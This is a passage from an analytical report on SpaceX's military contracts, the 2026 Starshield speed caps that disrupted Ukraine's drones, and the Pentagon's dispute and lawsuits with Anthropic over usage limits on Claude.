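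Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees the Space Force's launch purchases, was calmer. He said he was not worried about being able to fly any of the missions, and that the service was working out how best to support those customers. He admitted there would be temporary difficulties while new launch companies started flying.

Zarybnisky may be right about the next two years. SpaceX still takes military work, and in July it won $1.6 billion for 18 Falcon 9 launches, about $89 million each, which it should complete by the end of 2027. The Space Force awarded the work two months after stating its needs, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force Awards Task Orders to Launch Space Based Sensing and Targeting*. SpaceX did not answer Politico's questions, so its reasons for declining the other three are unknown. Most likely, they would fly too late for Falcon 9 or do not suit Starship.

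If so, Zarybnisky's reassurance depends on Vulcan and New Glenn being ready by 2029, and both have a record of delays. The Space Force could also design its new satellites to fit several rockets, as it did with GPS. It cannot yet design them to fit Starship, because SpaceX has not published the dimensions.

### Two large awards in four days

On 26 May, the day Reuters published its story about the drone fees, the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion for the Space Data Network Backbone, the communications network formerly called MILNET. SpaceX must deliver a working prototype by the end of 2027 at a fixed price, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity*.

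Three days later the company won $4.16 billion for satellites that will track aircraft and other airborne targets from orbit. The military has traditionally done this with radar planes, but longer-range enemy defences make it harder for the planes to get close enough. The Space Force expects to have the first satellites in place by 2028. Both systems use Starshield technology, and the 18 launches bought in July are for the same two kinds of work, so SpaceX will apparently launch satellites it also built.

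Colonel Ryan Frazier, who oversees both projects, promised in Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* that the service would "not leverage any one single provider" for tracking. He said it had already selected a pool of companies and expected to make several more awards within a year. There may be money for those awards, since Congress had set aside $9.2 billion for tracking targets as part of the Golden Dome missile shield, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $4.16B Space Force contract to detect airborne moving targets* (2026). But the Space Force has not named the other companies in the pool, so it is hard to judge whether any of them could replace SpaceX.

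An editorial in SatNews (2026) argued that this was the week the Pentagon in effect gave up on having several suppliers. On the day of the first award, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee proposed dissolving the Space Development Agency as a separate organisation. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, had founded the agency in 2019, while he was a Pentagon official, to stop any one contractor from owning the military's satellites in low orbit. The Space Force requested no money for the agency's third batch of relay satellites in its 2027 budget. Two of the three missions SpaceX declined to launch that autumn were also the agency's.

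The Space Force replies that the new network will have an open design that other companies can join. The editorial questions this, citing GPS receivers. The technical standard was public, but a handful of firms with military certification ended up with most of the business. The warning is fair, because a company that joins a network later has to fit in with whatever the first one built. But the editorial is wrong to treat the matter as settled, since Blue Origin can rebuild its pad and the government will own the communications satellites. A large second award for tracking by mid-2027 would be good evidence that the Space Force intends to let other companies join.

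Musk also co-directs Project Meridian, a study that will advise the Pentagon on which weapons to develop over the next 10 to 20 years, according to YAC News. Nine current and former officials told Politico that his role raised concerns about conflicts of interest, Boggioni reports. The Pentagon says that MITRE, the non-profit organisation running the study, applies safeguards against such conflicts, but the published accounts do not describe them. The usual safeguard, keeping an adviser out of decisions about his own company's products, would do little here, because a recommendation to buy more long-range drones and fewer crewed aircraft would increase demand for Starshield even if it did not mention SpaceX.

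### Who depends on whom

The US government accounted for 25.2 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent in 2025, according to prospectus figures cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion. No other customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue.

24/7 Wall St. takes this as a sign of how fragile SpaceX is. The government can cancel the company's contracts at any time without notice, and can bar it from new ones. But when officials reviewed those contracts in 2025, they found that the right to cancel was of little use because the government had no alternative supplier.

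SpaceX can also rely on income from Starlink. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*, the network brought in $11.4 billion in 2025. Its adjusted profit of $7.1 billion was larger than the whole company's because the AI business lost money.

The company's reliance on government money may soon grow, though. The two May awards and the July launches total about $8 billion, roughly twice what SpaceX earned from the government in 2025, and most of the work is due by 2028. SpaceX also told investors that its government business could suffer if its relationship with the Trump administration worsened. It also worries that foreign governments and companies may not want to buy from a firm they associate with the American military, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

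SpaceX depends on the government more for permission than for money. It needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and radio frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission. Current FAA rules bar Starship from flying back from orbit to its launch site without a waiver, and SpaceX needs such landings to reuse the whole rocket quickly. The orbital data centres will need many more approvals, in the United States and abroad. SpaceX lists these requirements among its business risks. A long delay to Starship would probably hurt the company more than losing any single military contract.

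Officials would struggle to use this power in a dispute over prices. The FAA issues licences mainly on grounds of public safety, and a court would look closely at a refusal that followed an argument about drone subscriptions. Withholding a Starship licence would also delay the only rocket SpaceX is offering in place of Falcon 9, when the Pentagon is already short of launches.

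## October to December 2026: the Starshield speed limits in Ukraine

During the Iran war, SpaceX argued with the Pentagon about money but kept the Pentagon's drones connected. In October 2026, Ukraine's drones lost their connections, even though the US government had bought their Starshield service partly to get communications it controlled.

### From the first cap to the second

Around 13 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine stopped working on fast-moving objects. Serhii Beskrestnov, a military communications specialist who advises Zelenskyy, wrote on Telegram the next day that they now worked only at speeds up to 100 mph (161 km/h). He said nobody had warned Ukraine's forces and that the limit had disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

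Early reports of the limit differed. According to a letter from nine senators, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), a Ukrainian military test on 14 October reportedly found restrictions above about 63 mph, while SpaceX acknowledged a limit of 100 mph. Because 63 mph is close to 100 km/h, somebody may have confused the units, either in reporting the test or in setting the limit. SpaceX may also have started with a stricter limit and then loosened it. The Straits Times reported that a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that terminals were working in motion again, but only at up to 160 km/h. On 19 October, Zelenskyy said that equipment was cutting out at speeds from 130 to 161 km/h, depending on the part of the front, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026).

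American officials declared too early that the problem was solved. Rubio said on 17 October that he understood the speed had been restored. Trump also said the restrictions were over, but defence officials contradicted him on 23 October (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*, 2026). Kyiv said the next day that the service was working again.

It worked for a little over two weeks. On 12 November Zelenskyy reported "systematic speed restrictions" along the whole front line and over Russian-occupied territory. He soon added that they had been in place for five days, which puts their return at about 9 November. The limit was again 161 km/h, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reported that SpaceX representatives blamed technical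 issues. Zelenskyy said he did not believe them.

By late November the cap covered a smaller area. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 27 November 2026) reports a senior member of the Ukrainian military as saying that the cap now applied only over Russian-occupied territory. It is less clear what happened to the service in the first days of December, when the public argument was mostly about who was responsible.

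### Why 161 km/h is too slow for an interceptor

An interceptor is a small drone that a pilot steers into an incoming drone. The pilot now has to stay below the speed cap or lose the satellite link, and with it control of the interceptor. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the cap forced some of Ukraine's most-used drones to fly at no more than half their previous speed, which implies they had been flying at about 320 km/h.

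Russia's propeller-driven Shahed-type attack drones fly at about 180 km/h and the jet-powered versions at about 350 km/h, though speeds vary by model. An interceptor flying at 320 km/h gains on the propeller version at 140 km/h, so it can close a 5 km gap in just over two minutes. At 160 km/h, the gap grows by 20 km every hour, and the interceptor can't catch the drone from behind.

A jet-powered drone is harder to catch even without the cap. In this example the uncapped interceptor is slower than its target, so the crew has to launch it from ahead of the target and fly it across the target's path. The area one crew can protect depends on how far its interceptor can fly before the target goes past. If the crew detects the jet 20 km away, it has about three and a half minutes. In that time the interceptor covers 18 km at full speed but only 9 km under the cap. The cap therefore halves the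 radius the crew can cover and cuts the area to a quarter.

The speed limit also gives the pilot only one pass at a propeller drone, because an interceptor that misses can no longer turn round and catch it.

Strike drones face a different problem, because a drone flying at half the speed spends twice as long within range of Russian air defences. Cook reports that Ukraine uses Starshield to guide attacks on depots, command posts and supply lines up to 125 miles behind the front. According to Myronyshena, the speed cap has particularly affected medium-range drones such as the FP-2, which can carry 200 kg and fly up to 700 km.

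Zelenskyy told the BBC in an interview published on 26 November that the restrictions were still making it harder to shoot down attack drones, even though the cap by then applied only over occupied land and interceptors should have been able to fly at full speed over the rest of Ukraine. *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC* (Goncharova, 2026) reports that drone operators told the BBC their interceptors could not keep up and some Shaheds were getting deeper into the country. The most likely explanation is that crews could no longer meet the drones over occupied territory and had to wait for them to cross the front, which left less time to stop them.

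Zelenskyy also objected that restricting the service over occupied land partly recognised that land as no longer Ukraine's.

### How much harm the cap did

It is physically plausible that the cap did harm, but the published evidence does not show how much. Beskrestnov did not say how many missions it had disrupted. Myronyshena's military sources described "extremely high" losses of strike drones on some missions and said that commanders had cancelled others, but they gave no numbers either. Ukraine has a good reason to keep such figures secret, because Russia could use them to judge how well the restrictions were working.

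Zelenskyy told the BBC that Ukraine was intercepting about 70 percent of Russia's fastest drones. He did not give a comparable rate from before the cap, so the figure cannot show the cap's effect. Ukraine was also short of American air defence missiles at the time, and Russia was attacking more heavily ahead of winter.

In a letter to Musk published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons gave a larger number. They wrote that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine during the October restrictions, which they dated from 13 to 24 October. Their footnote cites a *Kyiv Post* article about 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones in a single week. Interceptor drones did not target the bombs, and the total measures how much Russia fired, not how much more got through because of the cap.

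American diplomats, soldiers and security staff in Kyiv reportedly had trouble reaching shelters during Russian air raids in October. In their letter of 15 October, the nine senators treated this as separate from the speed limits, with an unclear cause possibly connected with faults in the warning systems or interruptions in intelligence sharing. By 13 November, Shaheen and Coons were writing that the Starlink and Starshield restrictions had endangered American personnel. They added that congressional staff in Ukraine had experienced the slowdown themselves, but this does not show that the slowdown caused the trouble reaching shelters.

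Zelenskyy warned in mid-November that the speed limit was making it harder to protect power stations and other energy sites, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses* (2026). Some members of Congress said that people had died because of the restrictions. That is probably true, given how many drones Russia was launching, but no published figure links particular deaths or damaged power stations to the speed limit.

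### Eleven accounts of who decided

The first cap came during a bad week for relations between the United States and Ukraine. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections. His envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, told Ukrainian officials in Miami on 9 October that the United States was frustrated with the strikes, and defended a deal for Russia to supply diesel to the United States and other countries. Zelenskyy called the American decision "weak", and Trump called for elections in Ukraine. Reuters reported that American officials had also privately threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches.

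The timing suggests a political motive, but it doesn't show whose. Musk was an ally of Trump and had his own objections to what Ukraine was doing with the network.

Reuters first reported that the order came from the White House. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Musk had ordered the restrictions, and *The Telegraph* that he had proposed them to Trump, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). People familiar with the matter also described a decision by Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* (2026). A later CNN report, which appears in Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, pointed back to the White House. The main accounts, with the public statements, are these:

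| Who | When (2026) | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 15 October | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield |
| Reuters' sources | 15 October | Someone in the White House ordered the limit, and Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to slow down |
| A senior US official | 15 October | The president never made such a request |
| *The Telegraph*'s sources | 16 October | Musk proposed a limit to Trump; one source says Trump agreed |
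| Trump | 16 October | He did not order the limit and did not know who had |
| Rubio | 17 October | Nobody at the White House ordered it; it "sort of happened" |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | 20 October | Washington gave no order, and the provider may make such decisions under its terms of service |
| Sources for *The Wall Street Journal* and CBS | 20 October | Musk made the decision |
| Rubio | 21 October | Access to Starlink is up to SpaceX |
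| SpaceX | 14 November | It introduced no new restrictions and made no changes |
| CNN's source | 20 November | SpaceX executives and defence officials privately told some lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House |

### Which accounts can be true together

Reuters' report and the *Journal*'s could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. For example, Musk could have wanted a limit and mentioned it to Trump or his staff, met no objection, and someone in the White House could then have told the Pentagon. People who knew about that message would describe a White House order, while people who knew the idea came from Musk would describe it as his decision.

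*The Telegraph*'s account is similar, but only one of its four sources said that Trump agreed. Some officials told the *Journal* that Musk had acted alone and that Trump had given no specific order, but the paper also reported that Musk had spoken to Trump and other senior officials before imposing the limit.

The official denials are mostly consistent with such an arrangement. The statement that the president never made the request would be true if an aide had made it, or if Musk had asked and Trump had said yes. The White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether other officials might have been involved. Trump's remark to reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", is harder to reconcile with the *Journal*'s report. Two of the newspaper's sources said Trump and Musk had discussed the decision by phone shortly after it became public.

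Rubio's first denial covered everyone in the White House, so it directly conflicts with Reuters' report. The two could still be compatible if the message to the Pentagon only relayed a decision Musk had already made. But a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that when Kyiv called Washington for an explanation, it was told the White House had made the decision, so either that explanation or Rubio's denial was wrong.

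Another possible explanation is that SpaceX withdrew the Starshield access that the Pentagon had bought for Ukraine's Starlink terminals, or began treating those terminals as commercial ones. Its ordinary 100 mph limit could then have applied to them. According to h.ua, Rubio said on 17 October that Ukraine's terminals did not then have the military package. A week later Musk wrote that Ukraine's military had violated Starlink's terms by using the service for offensive drone strikes, and that this "loophole" had been closed the week before. If so, Hegseth could say that nobody had altered Starshield and still cite the terms of service.

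This would explain why the military service suddenly had a limit already found in SpaceX's consumer plans. But it doesn't fit Beskrestnov's account. He said the limit affected the military package itself, and earlier restrictions already kept Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- or long-range strikes. The explanation also leaves open who decided to treat the terminals differently.

Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, suggested in October that the cause might have been technical. That is unlikely for the first cap, because SpaceX reportedly acknowledged a restriction at 100 mph. It is more plausible for the second, which SpaceX attributed to a technical issue. The company had capped speeds over Ukraine in January to stop Russian drones, so a software update could have restored the old setting by accident. But 18 days after the second cap began, it still affected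 occupied territory, while service elsewhere in Ukraine had reportedly returned to normal, and an accidental cap would seldom follow a front line that closely for that long. SpaceX's denial could still be narrowly accurate if the company considered the restriction an old one, or if someone in the government had set it.

Most likely, somebody set the October limit deliberately, SpaceX applied it, and at least one person in the White House knew about it when the message reached the Pentagon. It is less certain who proposed it. CNN's report makes it somewhat more likely that the White House did, because SpaceX and the Pentagon had been blaming each other in public and were now reportedly giving lawmakers the same answer in private. But CNN attributed this to a single source, and both SpaceX and the Pentagon would benefit from blaming someone else.

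There may never have been a formal order. A phone call between people who know each other can change the network without leaving a record of who was in charge. As the uproar grew, SpaceX representatives contacted the White House to agree on a statement that they had coordinated their actions, the *Journal* reported, and Vice President JD Vance hinted publicly at such coordination. If SpaceX had received written instructions, it could have cited them. Informal requests also had precedent. Reuters found that both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX several times to switch Starlink on or off in various places, according to Raw Story's *Bombshell report guts Marco Rubio’s claim White House ‘cannot direct’ Musk* (2026).

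### A right that neither side claims

Musk and Hegseth each said the other side held a right that parties to a contract dispute usually claim for themselves. Musk, the supplier, said the customer decides how fast a Starshield terminal may move. Hegseth, whose department pays for the service, said the supplier may decide.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, disagreed with Hegseth. He wrote to Musk that the US government had bought the service under contract, and that SpaceX had no right to change it unilaterally just because it ran over commercial Starlink satellites (Himes, 2026).

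The contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The nine senators understood that the Space Force administers at least some of the contracts, and that Ukraine had access at unlimited speeds before October. Those speeds may have been a contractual promise, which SpaceX would have had no right to break, or a default setting, which it may have been free to change.

If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon paid for a wartime service that its supplier could make useless for fast drones without warning. If Musk is right, the government had the control it wanted, and Hegseth either did not know this or misdescribed it. If Himes is right, SpaceX may have breached the contract by acting alone, which could have given the Pentagon a claim against it. Hegseth weakened any such claim by saying publicly that SpaceX was entitled to act.

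Even though Starshield was a paid government service, US officials disagreed about who could change it. Their disagreement does not prove that the contract was vague, because they may have had political reasons to misdescribe a clear one. Ukraine was not the customer and could do little except ask. Zelenskyy told the BBC that SpaceX was "technically" responsible, but that he did not know who was responsible politically. He compared asking the two sides to "ping pong".

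Even a contract that clearly assigned authority would need a way to show when someone had used that authority. SpaceX's network should hold records of when the limit changed and whose instructions staff followed. Congress has been trying to get those records, which could probably settle much of the argument quickly.

### Congress looks for an answer

The nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring III, on 15 October. They asked whether any US official had directed, authorised or approved the changes, or had known about them in advance.

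The inspector general replied on 27 October that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reported that his office considered it a contractual matter. This makes some sense, because the Space Force runs the contracts and belongs to the Department of the Air Force. But part of the senators' question was whether the Pentagon itself had approved the cap, and the inspector general was sending that question back to the Pentagon. The Air Force had already declined to answer questions about the slowdown. A spokeswoman for the inspector general said the office might reconsider if new information emerged.

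House members from Silicon Valley wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, asking for a government-wide investigation. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they argued that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions by itself or the president had restricted an ally's military communications, and that both possibilities were alarming. The two are not exclusive, since Musk could have proposed limits that Trump then approved. The members also worried that foreign customers of other American technology companies might conclude that a service from the United States could stop for political reasons. Ukraine was already looking for alternatives, and after the October slowdown its defence ministry agreed to explore building a satellite communications system with two Finnish companies, Iceye and Nokia.

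Shaheen and Coons wrote to Musk on 13 November, after the cap had returned. They asked SpaceX to preserve its contracts, network logs and records of configuration changes, including the names of the people who had authorised or made them. They also asked it to preserve its communications with Trump, the White House and the Pentagon, and what it had told investors about who controlled Starlink and Starshield, which was sensitive because the company had just sold shares to the public. The request went back to 1 September and covered private devices and encrypted messages.

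The senators asked for written confirmation and for answers to their questions by 30 November. SpaceX does not appear to have replied publicly, though it may have replied privately. Shaheen and Coons belong to the Senate's minority party and their letter did not have the force of a subpoena, so the deadline put little legal pressure on the company.

Himes is due to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee when the Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. In his letter of 20 November he told Musk that committee staff had asked SpaceX several times for a briefing without getting a substantive response. He asked the company what had changed in October and why, whether a US official had directed the change, and which parts of Ukraine still lacked the service.

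Himes wrote that until he received satisfactory answers, it would be difficult for him to keep supporting funds for government-owned systems that SpaceX develops. Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026) first reported, in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*, that he had given the same warning to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNN quoted that message, in which he said the committee could not fund government systems "that the government will not fully control".

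Mollman describes two ways Himes could act on this. The annual bill that authorises intelligence spending can withhold money for particular projects until an agency or company meets certain conditions, which is known as ring-fencing. Himes could also ask the committees that allocate the money to block it or spend it on something else. He had done neither by late November, and it was unclear whether enough of Congress would support him.

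Ukraine lost a service that ran on SpaceX's commercial satellites, but Himes was threatening to cut funds for systems that the government would own. Those systems should give officials more control than a subscription does, so cutting their funds could leave the Pentagon relying on subscriptions for longer. Himes would presumably reply that the government had supposedly controlled Ukraine's Starshield service too, and that he needs to know what happened there before he funds more systems on similar assurances.

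Republicans also raised questions. Representative Mike Turner of Ohio, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, called for a congressional investigation in October. On 6 December he and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania questioned on CBS whether essential military services should depend so heavily on a private company's network. *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that one of them suggested the Pentagon might develop its own satellite communications system. The other wanted Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together.

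## 2025 and 2026: AI labs become military suppliers

In October 2026 Hegseth said that SpaceX's terms of service might let the company slow down Ukraine's drones. He had been much less tolerant of Anthropic's terms in February. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for two purposes, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and ordered every company that sells to the US military to stop doing business with it. One difference is that Anthropic was restricting the Pentagon's own work, while the Starshield cap restricted an ally's. Another is that the Pentagon could replace Claude within months, though it still needed Claude for the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order.

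### The July 2025 agreements and the route through Palantir

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired four leading AI labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under agreements worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the labs agreed to build prototypes for combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. According to the article, these prototypes became the basis of AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

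The money mattered little to Anthropic. Its two-year agreement could bring in at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026) gives for February 2026.

Claude had reached the military earlier, through other companies. American intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on partners' platforms. These details come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Palantir was the most important partner. Its Maven Smart System helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. The Pentagon raised the value of its Maven contract from $480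 million to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first leading lab on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. These checks protect the government, but they make it harder to bring in a replacement quickly.

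Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude, running inside Maven, was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. According to media reports in the court record, Claude also had a role in the 3 January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, in December 2025 (DefenseScoop 2026).

### What Anthropic could control

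Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than SpaceX has over a Starshield terminal. Once Anthropic had handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what users typed. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The customer promised to follow the usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The government at first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models, but later backed away from that claim and did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access.

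The company's influence came earlier, when it trained each model. Engineers can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so they train a new model and replace the old one. A lab can make the new model more or less willing to do certain work, and customers might not notice until they ask for it. A similar problem arose in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody has shown that the refusals were deliberate.

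Once a model was tested and installed, the Pentagon could keep using it without Anthropic's help. But with an old model it would soon fall behind, and it relied on the company for the next one.

### The two excluded uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

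Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave both technical and moral reasons. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control, and a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A military can test Claude's reliability for itself, but the surveillance argument is a judgment about what the law should say, and the Pentagon had more reason to object to a supplier making that judgment.

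On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Tillipman notes that Hegseth gave officials 180 days to do so and told them to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. Those constraints could include refusals that a lab has trained into a model as well as contract clauses.

Two incidents added to the distrust. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic suggested at a 4 December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to Michael it sounded like asking a supplier for permission mid-operation. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, apparently the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether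 Anthropic would disable its software. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the dispute came to a head, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

### The deadline and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. That Cold War law lets the government direct private production for national defence.

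Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies already using them, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

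Michael did not complete the four-page memo setting out the risk until 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would treat Anthropic as essential while the designation would treat it as a danger. The threats are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because a government can depend on a supplier it does not trust, as the Pentagon did when it launched satellites with Russian rocket engines. Michael's email is harder to explain, because he had just described Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable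 threat.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains much of the difference between the results. The table draws on Judge Lin's order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
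|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | A similar list that also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

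Judge Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier, which Anthropic did not dispute.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law, and that it was enough that the company shaped what Claude would and would not do. Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch, but the majority pointed out that it trains every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other words on the list. She concluded that it required deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

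The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority blamed its refusal to accept a contract term. Both probably played a part. The refusal clearly mattered, because Hegseth set his deadline over the contract term. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth complained at length in his announcement about the company's arrogance and ideology. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude better than it explains why Hegseth also told suppliers of unrelated goods, such as army boots, to stop using it.

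On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

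For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from what contractors build for them. Other agencies can use it, and defence contractors can use it in their unrelated business.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The government's best argument is that people accountable to voters should decide how the military uses AI. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and an elected president commands it. If each AI lab adds its own list of forbidden uses, unelected people decide which lawful operations the military can carry out with the best tools. The limits are also unclear in borderline cases. An officer defending a ship against a swarm of drones may have seconds to decide how much to leave to the software, and should not have to wonder whether the lab would call it autonomous warfare.

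Katsas raised the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judges are also badly placed to second-guess the Pentagon during a war. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital technology.

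Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining a sale, not interfering with an operation. It stated its limits in advance and offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and the government can still carry out any lawful operation with another company's model or with none. A lab also knows things about its models' failures that a buyer may not, and it would be odd to punish a manufacturer for saying that its product is unsafe for a certain job.

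Both arguments are good, and which is stronger depends largely on whether the government has a substitute. When a company refuses to supply something, the government can go to another supplier if there is one, but otherwise the refusal works as a veto, whatever the company intends. In February 2026 the Pentagon was somewhere in between. It had agreements with three other labs but, as Michael later admitted, had relied on a single model. That reliance, for which the Pentagon was mostly responsible, made Anthropic's refusal more serious.

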